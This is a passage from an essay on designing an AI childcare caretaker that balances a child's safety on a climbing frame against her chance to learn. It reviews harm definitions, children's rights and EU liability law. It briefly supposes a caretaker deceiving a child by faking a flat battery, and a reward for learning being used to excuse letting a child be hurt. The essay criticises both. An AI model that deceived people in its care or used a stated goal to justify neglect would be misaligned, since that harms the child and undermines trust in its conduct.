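The last approach adds a term for the child's future abilities, so that the caretaker has a reason of its own to let her practise. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, tested an objective of this kind on people learning to drive in a simulator. Their system scores each possible course of action by

J = w₁ × learnability + w₂ × task reward

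The designer chooses the weights w₁ and w₂. A situation's "learnability" is how much better a learner is likely to do there with help than without it. A bend she can already take alone scores low, and so does one where help would make no difference. The system steers her towards situations between these extremes and reduces its help when she gets there.

In one experiment, 30 people drove two laps of a race track alone, then two practice laps, then two more alone. Ten practised with the new system, ten with ordinary assistance that blended their steering with an expert's, and ten without help. Those with the new system cut their lap times about five times as much as those with ordinary assistance, and they had fewer than half as many collisions in practice as those without help. But those who practised without help improved their lap times the most. In a second experiment, 30 people learned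 to park. The new system's advantage was clearest when they later had to start from an unfamiliar angle, although ordinary assistance had kept them safer during practice.

This is some of the best evidence that an objective can both protect a learner and develop her skill. But most of the 60 participants were university students, and the experiments measured skill immediately after practice, not weeks later. Crashes in a simulator also hurt nobody, which hides a problem with the learnability score. Help makes the greatest difference where a learner would do very badly without it. On a climbing frame, the rung where the girl would fall without the arm might therefore score highest, and the system would loosen its hold on her there. It would need a separate limit on serious harm that no learnability score could override.

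Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose something broader than skill at one task. Their system tries to preserve people's power, which they define by how many different goals a person could attain. If C is roughly the chance that she would attain a particular goal, with a discount for delay, her power is

I = log₂ of the sum of C² over all possible goals

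A girl who could always reach any of four places on the frame would score 2. If she had only a 50% chance of reaching each place, she would score 0. Her score therefore rises as practice makes her more reliable, and the system doesn't have to know which place she wants to reach. Heitzig and Potham expect such a system to avoid irreversible changes and protect people from harm, but they base this on theory and simple situations, not trials with people.

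Heitzig and Potham's formula measures what a person could attain while the AI keeps acting as it normally does. A robot that lifted the girl to any rung she named would earn a high score, though she had learned nothing about climbing. To reward the child's own ability, a designer would have to calculate the score as if the robot were absent. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant that increases one person's options can also reduce a bystander's. A caretaker might do this to other children if it kept the whole climbing frame clear for one child. Heitzig and Potham try to prevent this by adding up power across people in a way that favours those with the least.

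The most serious danger of any reward for learning is that it could justify neglect. In the example, selective prevention always beats no prevention if both policies allow the same practice, because it gives the same protection later and results in 9 fewer units of harm during care. But the system's model might predict that catching a child reduces what she learns. If the estimated benefit of practice were more than 18 percentage points higher without catching, such as 50% rather than 30%, the system would let her fall. Nobody has measured either figure, so a company could easily choose values that saved it the cost of an arm to catch her, or excuse a broken leg as necessary for her education.

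Overestimating how much children learn can also make no prevention look better than full prevention. If a designer assumed that practice cut later risk by 60%, no prevention would appear to result in a total harm of 40. If the true figure were 10%, the total would be 65, which is 15 more than under full prevention. A fixed cap on serious harm would limit the damage from this kind of mistake. So would testing what children can do without the caretaker, as researchers do when they withdraw help at the end of an experiment, instead of relying on the system's own estimate of what the children learned.

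### Whether letting a child fall counts as harming her

So far, harm has meant anything bad that happens to the child. A designer could instead tell the caretaker not to cause harm, and it might then have no reason to stop her from climbing. Developers already draw on this distinction. In guidance reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether it would be the proximate cause of a harm, along with how likely, severe and reversible the harm is. Philosophers have long disputed whether the distinction matters morally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists hold that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and almost all their opponents disagree.

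Richens and colleagues define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the system had taken some default action. The harm is the average of

max(0, U_default − U_actual)

over the ways that things could have gone. They illustrate it with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, and another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% alive. But half of those killed by the second treatment would have recovered without it, so it harms 10% of patients, while the first treatment harms none.

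Whether a caretaker harms a girl by letting her fall depends on the default action. It harms her if the default is to catch her, but not if the default is to do nothing. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever uses the definition, but their examples suggest how to make it. A passer-by who doesn't treat a dying patient fails to benefit him, whereas a doctor who neglects the standard treatment harms him, because she had a duty to treat him. A caretaker that parents have put in charge of a child is more like the doctor.

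Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare the outcome with a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. An action harms someone if two conditions hold: she ends up below the default level, and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. Doing nothing can be a cause, so a caretaker that could have caught the girl may have harmed her by keeping still. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues measure the amount as

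max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

where u is her actual wellbeing, u′ her wellbeing under the better alternative, and d the default level.

Suppose a girl's wellbeing, in invented scores, is 1 if she finishes a climb, 0.95 if the caretaker stops her, 0.9 if she bruises a knee, and 0.5 if she breaks a wrist. If the arm catches her, she finishes the climb. The two definitions give the following amounts of harm.

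| Definition and default | Letting her fall and bruise a knee | Letting her fall and break a wrist | Stopping a climb she would have finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, default is to do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Counterfactual, default is to catch her if she slips | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Causal, default level is 0.95 (safe and unhurt) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Causal, default level is 0.9 (a bruise is normal) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

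If the default is doing nothing, only the overprotective act counts as harm, so a caretaker could watch a child break her wrist without being counted as harming her. If the default level is "safe and unhurt", stopping her climb doesn't count as harm but every bruise does, which brings back the incentive to prevent everything. A default level that includes ordinary bruises works much like a severity threshold. It may be the most sensible of the four for judging a single fall, but it also treats a single stopped climb as harmless. Even if the caretaker stopped 1,000 climbs, none would count as harm unless somebody also judged the childhood as a whole.

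Each team has criticised the other's definition in ways that matter for a caretaker. Beckers and colleagues object that comparing an action with a default can excuse too much. If the default is to follow the guidelines, and a doctor does so but the patient has a terrible allergic reaction, the definition may not count this as harm. A manufacturer could make its own operating procedure the default and conclude that its caretakers never harm anyone. Richens and colleagues reply that a doctor's treatment can also be compared with no treatment, and that the causal definition makes people too easy to blame because it compares each outcome with the best alternative in that individual case. By that standard, even the treatment that never made anyone worse off harms 16% of patients, because they died but would have lived on the other treatment. Nearly every fall was avoidable in hindsight, so a caretaker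 judged this way would have a strong reason to prevent them all.

Under the causal definition, whether a caretaker "strictly" harms someone also depends on its other options. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse crash. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him, because the alternative was worse. If it could have alerted Bob, who would then have avoided both crashes, it strictly harmed him. A caretaker that bruises a girl's arm by grabbing her could use the same defence only if it had no gentler option, such as asking her a question ten seconds earlier.

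Philosophers haven't settled whether failing to help someone harms her. In a standard example, Batman considers giving Robin some golf clubs but keeps them. Robin is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, but it sounds odd to say he was harmed. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) treats such cases as one of the most serious problems for counterfactual definitions of harm. *Harming by Failing to Benefit* (2017) accepts that these cases are harms and calls them "preventive harm", so letting a child fall could count as harming her. *Harming as making worse off* counts only events that make someone as badly off as she is, not those that merely allow it, so letting the child fall might not count as harm. Moving a loose bolt into her path would count as harm on either view.

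Even with a settled definition of harm, a caretaker that chose whichever option harmed fewer children could prefer option A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows this kind of cycle with three imaginary tuberculosis treatments and six outcomes, scored from 1 for death to 6 for a complete cure.

| Option | Outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
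| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two-thirds do better on none than on weak ones. Comparing the treatments in pairs therefore ranks them in a circle. A caretaker choosing between letting a child climb, coaching her and holding her could face the same problem. Comparing average outcomes avoids it because each option then has a single score, and Sawant and Stensrud recommend defining harm this way.

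*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) offers a test that may suit caretakers better than any single default. Under this test, an AI harms people if it leaves them worse off overall than they would have been either without it or with a more responsibly designed AI. A caretaker that banned all climbing could fail the first comparison, because many children would be better off without the caretaker. One that watched a girl fall onto concrete would fail the second, because a better-designed caretaker would have caught her.

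### An order of responses at the climbing frame

No single formula sets a safe limit, but the formulas have different weaknesses, so a designer could combine several. The caretaker could work under a fixed limit on serious harm, ignore most minor harm below it, give each child more freedom as her skill grows, and use the gentlest response that works. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of people solving logic puzzles, recommends that AI assistants do something similar by encouraging a first attempt, delaying help, giving partial hints and prompting people to reflect. On the climbing frame, the caretaker could respond as follows.

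| Response | What triggers it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remove hazards | An inspection finds a danger that the child can't recognise or manage | Report a loose bolt and close that side of the frame until an adult has tightened it |
| Soften the landing | A fall from the highest point she can reach could do lasting damage | Ask for deeper bark chips before anyone climbs |
| Watch | She starts a climb within her allowance | Keep the arm still and say nothing |
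| Ask a question | She seems stuck, or is about to try something well beyond her record, but a serious injury remains unlikely | Ask how she plans to get down |
| Warn | She is approaching a danger that she may not have noticed, and she has time to act on the warning | Tell her that the next rung is wet |
| Stop | The chance of a serious injury passes the fixed limit, and a gentler response has failed or would come too late | Catch her as she falls head first, or hold her back from a cracked rail |

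The first two responses come before the climb, as they would in a playground's risk-benefit assessment, and don't take away any of the girl's practice. Once she is climbing, the triggers become stricter because mistaken responses do more harm. An unnecessary question distracts her briefly. An unnecessary warning may frighten her or solve a problem she was about to solve, and an unnecessary stop ends the attempt. If the caretaker is unsure whether she is in trouble and she has time to answer, it should therefore ask her rather than grab her.

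The caretaker shouldn't intervene just because a climbing child slips. If she is half a metre above deep bark chips, the worst likely result is a bruise, and the caretaker can let her fall. If she is two metres up and tipping backwards, it should catch her. Waiting until she has slipped lets her feel the mistake, but the caretaker can wait only if its arm is fast enough to reach her in time and its grip is less dangerous than the fall.

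The worked example shows why the point at which an AI caretaker stops a climb shouldn't depend on an estimate of what the child is learning. If practice halves later risk and every climb contributes equally, the benefit of a climb outweighs its risk as long as the chance of a serious injury is below about 1 in 13,000. If practice cuts later risk by only 22%, the threshold is 1 in 200,000. The caretaker couldn't use a camera to distinguish between such small chances, so designers would have to choose triggers that a machine can detect, such as a drop greater than the surface can safely absorb, a cord around a child's neck or a broken rung.

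The caretaker also shouldn't work through the list of responses in order. If a girl is already falling, it should use the arm without asking a question first. A toddler who has just learned to walk may ignore every warning at the edge of a drop, so the caretaker would have to go straight from watching to stopping her. With an experienced eight-year-old, it might only watch for weeks.

After the caretaker stops the girl's climb, it should tell her what it saw and let her try again once the danger has gone. A false alarm would then delay her by a few minutes instead of ending the climb. If the arm had caught a real fall, the catch would count against her allowance, and her next attempt might start one rung lower.

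## Who may decide that a child can be hurt

If an AI caretaker could catch a four-year-old who slips while climbing but lets her fall onto bark chips, it has allowed an avoidable harm. She can't accept that risk for herself, as an adult climber can, because she doesn't understand what a fracture would mean or what she might gain from the climb. Somebody else has to accept it for her. Philosophers disagree about whether letting her fall counts as harming her, but whoever permits it still needs a good reason.

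### The right to play

Article 31 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child recognises a child's right to play. Most countries have ratified the convention, though the United States has not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* notes. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the treaty, defines play in *General comment No. 17* (2013) as something that children themselves start, control and structure, and lists uncertainty and challenge among its key characteristics. If adults control play too much, children lose some of its benefits. By this definition, a climb would no longer be play if a machine removed all the uncertainty from it.

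The committee also values play simply because children enjoy it. This gives parents a reason to allow climbing even if research later shows that it doesn't improve risk competence.

But the committee's passage on risk is hard to apply. The committee calls some risk "integral" to play and worries that fear is leading adults to monitor children more and restrict their freedom, but also states that children "must not be exposed to harm". Taken literally, these statements conflict, because some children who take risks will get hurt. The committee's examples of hazards to reduce include traffic and poor street lighting, so by "harm" it probably didn't mean grazes. Still, a designer can't work out from the right to play how large a chance of a broken wrist to accept.

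### The right to an open future

In 1980, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have "rights-in-trust", which adults must save for them until they are old enough to exercise those rights. A two-month-old can't walk down a pavement, but someone who cut off her legs would violate her future right to walk there. Feinberg collectively called these rights the child's right to an open future. According to *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), he compared their protector to a trustee, who guards the rights partly against the child herself.

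A caretaker could violate this right by letting a girl fall on her head, since she might lose most of her options. It could also do so by never letting her climb, since she might grow up without the skill or confidence to choose an active life.

Millum (2014), in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, objects that the right to an open future gives little guidance. If it means keeping every option open, it demands too much, since a child can't spend the same hour climbing and practising the piano. If it means keeping a reasonable range of options open, Feinberg's argument doesn't show which ones belong in the range. Millum also objects that respecting autonomy means respecting what an autonomous person decides now, and a young child isn't yet autonomous. In *No right to an open future* (2025), he concludes that claims made under this right actually rest on the child's interests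 and other accepted rights. For a caretaker, the question is then whether minor harm serves a child's interests, and the evidence on that is thin.

*Yes, we can! But should we?* (2026), a paper on deliberately shaping people's brains, argues that neither good intentions nor a child's eventual approval is enough to show that a choice made for her served her interests. One difficulty is that an upbringing also shapes the adult who judges it. A girl whom an arm always held might grow up disliking heights and be grateful for the arm, while a girl who often fell might be just as grateful for the falls.

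### The dignity of risk

In *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, whose title uses the term of its time, Perske (1972) argued that people with intellectual disabilities deserve a "fair and prudent share" of ordinary risk. Perske ran an association in Omaha for children with these disabilities and had toured services in Sweden and Denmark. In Stockholm, members of youth clubs had to find their own way to a clubroom in the city centre. In Örebro, deaf young men with intellectual disabilities worked at heavy lathes. They couldn't hear when a machine was about to break, so their foreman taught them to watch for it.

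Perske thought that removing all risk held people back and lowered them in the eyes of others. Meadours, a disabled person who campaigns for disability rights, and Gaventa make a similar case in *Dignity of Risk*. They warn that families and policymakers can be so keen to protect people that they take away important choices.

The argument carries over less well to small children. Perske mostly described teenagers and adults who could manage choices that others kept from them. A toddler at a pond can't manage that choice, so a caretaker who steps in isn't insulting the child's abilities. In one of Perske's own stories, a severely disabled ten-year-old wandered away from an institution into freezing woods, and two moderately disabled teenagers asked to join the search and found him. The teenagers had earned more responsibility, but the ten-year-old needed closer supervision. Perske also gave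 no injury figures, so his examples can't show how much harm the added risk caused.

In his account, the leaders of the Stockholm clubs sometimes arranged to be "called away" from an outing so that the members would have to manage alone. An AI caretaker could likewise fake a flat battery to make a child cope without it. That would be harder to defend than letting her try a climb she had chosen, because the caretaker would be deceiving her and imposing a challenge she hadn't asked for.

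### Certain scrapes and uncertain benefits

Under selective prevention, a child will almost certainly get scrapes but may not benefit from them. In the invented example used earlier to compare policies, she gets about 10 scrapes over 200 climbs, and her chance of a serious injury later falls from about 5% to 2.5%. Forty such children would get about 400 scrapes, and about one would avoid a serious injury she would otherwise have had. The other 39 would get their scrapes without that benefit, as would all 40 if practice turned out not to reduce later risk.

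*Yes, we can! But should we?* holds that the burden of justifying a choice for a child depends partly on how little we know about its consequences. That counts against both allowing harm in the hope of a benefit and preventing every climb, since nobody has measured the benefit of the first or the consequences of the second.

Uncertainty alone doesn't rule out allowing scrapes. If a designer thinks practice has a 50% chance of halving later risk and a 50% chance of doing nothing, the expected reduction is 25%. That is just above the 22% at which selective prevention becomes better than full prevention in the example, and the result depends on scrapes doing little harm. If a child were likely to suffer lasting damage, the benefit to the child would have to be far more certain.

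### Love, accountability and excuses

A mother who lets her daughter fall knows the girl, comforts her afterwards and lives with the result. A product does none of this out of love, even if its maker advertises it as caring. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’* argues that goodwill alone won't make products serve people who give and receive care, and calls for minimum standards and independent oversight.

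Love doesn't guarantee good judgement, and people who don't love a child often decide what risks she may take. A swimming teacher lets go of a nervous pupil, and a playground manager keeps the tall slide. This is acceptable because they are trained and must answer to someone if it goes wrong. An AI caretaker's lack of love is therefore a reason to hold the company behind it accountable, but not a reason for the caretaker to prevent every bruise.

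Accountability matters all the more because a company could excuse a cheap sensor by claiming that falls build resilience. HSE's guidance on play suggests a test for this excuse. It accepts risks that are part of an activity, but not risks that add nothing to it, such as those from badly maintained equipment. Misjudging a reach is part of climbing, but a camera failing to detect that a girl is tipping backwards is not, even if she learns something from the fall. To apply this test, an investigator would need to know whether the caretaker had chosen to let her fall or had tried to catch her and missed. The company would have to state beforehand which falls it meant to allow, and record what the caretaker was trying to do.

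### Setting the threshold

Parents are the obvious people to decide how much minor harm to allow. In interviews in *PACEE* (2025), a study of AI that helps parents teach young children about emotions, parents saw themselves as the main decision-makers and worried that the AI's interpretations might be unreliable or conflict with their own. They differed in when and how often they wanted help. But *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) ties parents' rights to the child's best interest, and concludes that parents have considerably fewer rights over their children than most people think.

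Regulators can protect children whose parents choose badly, but they may lean towards caution. According to *ChildAI-Gov* (Sigalapalli, 2026), rules for children's technology mostly treat children as objects of protection and do less to put their participation and agency into practice. Developers know most about how often their system fails, but they have money at stake. The child knows whether she is frightened or enjoying herself, but she may not know about a hazard such as a cracked rail.

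These strengths suggest a division of authority. A regulator could set a limit on the chance of serious harm, which neither a parent nor a company could raise. The developer would have to show that its caretaker stayed within that limit. Parents could then choose how many bruises and quarrels to allow, and the child could choose what to attempt.

The regulator's limit would leave some disagreements unresolved. It would stop a father from letting his son climb an unsafe tree, but not from banning climbing altogether, which parents can already do without a machine. The caretaker could still show him how many attempts it had stopped and what his son had managed elsewhere. Separated parents might choose different settings. If the stricter setting always applied, the more anxious parent would always decide, so it may be better to let each parent choose for the days when the child is with them.

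### How the child's say should grow

Under Article 12 of the Convention, adults must give a child's views weight according to her age and maturity. The UN Committee applies this to play and says that children's best interests, experiences and concerns should guide how much risk adults allow. It also says that adolescents need to take on more risk and challenge to develop.

A child's refusal to take a risk should carry weight at a younger age than her request to take one. The committee describes play as non-compulsory, so a four-year-old who wants to come down from the climbing frame should be able to, whatever her parents think the climb would teach her. Her wish to go higher needs more checking, because she may not understand the danger. By eight, she could help to write the climbing rules and ask a parent to review the caretaker's decision to stop her if she thought it was unfair. By 14,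 she could set most limits on minor harm herself, with the caretaker alerting her parents only to serious danger. Neugnot-Cerioli recommends a similar "calibrated autonomy", with protections and default settings that change as children develop, and wants children to help design the systems.

Parents may not give up control on this schedule. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research in which parents thought every digital possession should be open to monitoring, while teenagers strongly defended the privacy of their text messages. Saha and colleagues warn that smart-home systems could favour parents' decisions over children's. They also report doubts about whether the choices that minimally verbal autistic children make through AI reflect what the children want. A caretaker that recognised only a spoken "no" would miss a child's refusal if the child expressed it by pulling away.

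### When the same fall costs more

A child with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones brittle, can break a leg in a fall that would only bruise another child. A caretaker therefore has to judge the harm of a fall by what it would do to this particular child, not to an average one.

That needn't mean stopping her. In the earlier example, when each scrape counted as 3 units instead of 1, as it might for a child who hurts easily, full prevention came out better than selective prevention, at 50 units against 56. But if a softer surface halved the number of scrapes, the total for selective prevention would fall to 15 + 1 + 25 = 41. Changing the ground could therefore make climbing worthwhile again for a child with somewhat fragile skin or joints. For a child with very brittle bones, climbing may remain too dangerous, and she may need to find challenges in other games.

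Adults can also take risk away from disabled children without meaning to. The UN Committee points out that rehabilitation sessions can leave these children little time for activities of their own. Perske objected to simplifying a job for a disabled worker who could do the ordinary version just as safely. The same objection applies to a caretaker that gave a deaf girl a lower climbing limit because she couldn't hear its warnings, when it could have flashed a light.

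Trauma increases the harm a caretaker can do by intervening too little or too much. A child who has lived with violence may find a week of exclusion much harder to bear than her classmates would, but she may also be terrified by a mechanical arm that grabs her. Yu and colleagues found that parents and experts took a young person's trauma and mental health into account when judging risk. The UN Committee says that play can help children make sense of painful experiences, so keeping a traumatised child away from it could also hurt her.

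According to the UN Committee, most of the world's poorest children face physical hazards such as open sewers, polluted water and uncontrolled traffic. Practice cannot make these safe for a small child. A caretaker could protect a child by keeping her indoors, but she would lose the play that richer children have. The committee's remedies, which include closing local streets to traffic and giving school playgrounds safe boundaries, remove the hazard and let the child play.

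A minor injury can also cost a poor family more if a parent loses a day's pay to look after the child. Poorer families may be able to afford only a cheaper caretaker. If its cameras were worse, it would miss more dangers or stop more harmless climbs, so their children could end up with less protection, less practice or both.

### Liability for falls but not for lost skills

The EU's new Product Liability Directive shows how the law can push developers towards too much prevention. It covers software and, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes, treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) states that the Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing it into national law.

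Under the final text, published by the Council of the EU, an injured person must prove that a defective product caused a type of damage on a fixed list, but not that the manufacturer was careless. For products meant to prevent damage, such as smoke alarms, courts must consider any failure to prevent it. The table compares two possible claims.

| What matters to the claim | A girl breaks her wrist while the arm stays still | A woman never learned to judge a climb |
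|---|---|---|
| Damage | Personal injury is on the list | A missing skill is not on the list |
| Defect | The arm failed to prevent an injury | The arm kept her safe, as its maker promised |
| Cause | A video may show the fall and the arm | She would have to show how she would have developed without the arm |
| Time | She can claim soon after the fall | Her right to claim normally ends ten years after the product reached the market |

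The list does include medically recognised damage to psychological health. Someone who developed an anxiety disorder could therefore try to blame an overprotective caretaker, but the parenting studies show how hard it would be to prove that the caretaker caused it.

A developer wouldn't automatically be liable for a broken wrist. Under the Directive, courts judge a product by the safety the public at large is entitled to expect, and they must consider how the company presents it. A company could argue that nobody expects a climbing aid to prevent every fall, but a cautious one may not want to rely on this argument until courts have ruled on such a case. Few families would sue over a graze, but the caretaker can't predict which slip will cause a fracture, so the surest way to avoid claims over fractures is to stop children from climbing.

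The EU's AI Act could create some pressure in the other direction. Developers of systems it classes as high-risk must manage risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and consider whether a system is likely to adversely affect under-18s. A regulator could treat the loss of play as such a risk. But a child who missed out on play would still have no straightforward claim for compensation.

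### Assessments, settings and legal cover

A developer could publish a risk-benefit assessment before selling its caretaker, listing the falls the caretaker would allow and why. This would make it harder for the company to invent the excuse, after an accident, that the fall was meant to build resilience. But the company would be judging its own product, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) warns against copious paperwork as a "misguided security blanket". The assessment could also hurt the company in court, where accepting an occasional broken wrist would look callous beside a photograph of the injured child. Companies might respond by writing vague assessments, so an independent body would need to check them against records of injuries and of times the caretaker stopped a child from trying something.

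Letting parents choose the settings respects differences between families, but the developer still has reason to be cautious. Under the Directive, a manufacturer can't limit its liability to an injured person by contract, and that liability isn't reduced if someone else contributed to the damage. If a mother chose the "adventurous" setting and a defect in the caretaker's arm contributed to her daughter's fall, the company would still owe the girl full compensation. A warning on the settings screen wouldn't make a defective caretaker safe in law either.

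Settings also take time to manage. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) reports interviews with ten American parents, seven of whom had household incomes of at least $150,000. Seven of the ten imagined AI as a way to lighten the burden of caring for children. Parents who buy a caretaker for that reason may never adjust it, and then the developer decides, by setting the default, how often their children get hurt.

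Lawmakers could change the incentive more directly. The Directive exempts a manufacturer if complying with legal requirements caused the defect. If the law required caretakers to allow ordinary climbing above a suitable surface, a developer might be exempt when a child broke her wrist there. The exemption wouldn't cover an injury caused by a failed camera, because no law would have required the failure. But the child with the broken wrist might then get nothing, though she had no say in the rule. The Directive lets countries set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people who can't recover damages because nobody is liable. A levy on caretaker manufacturers could pay for her treatment without giving each company a reason to stop children from climbing.
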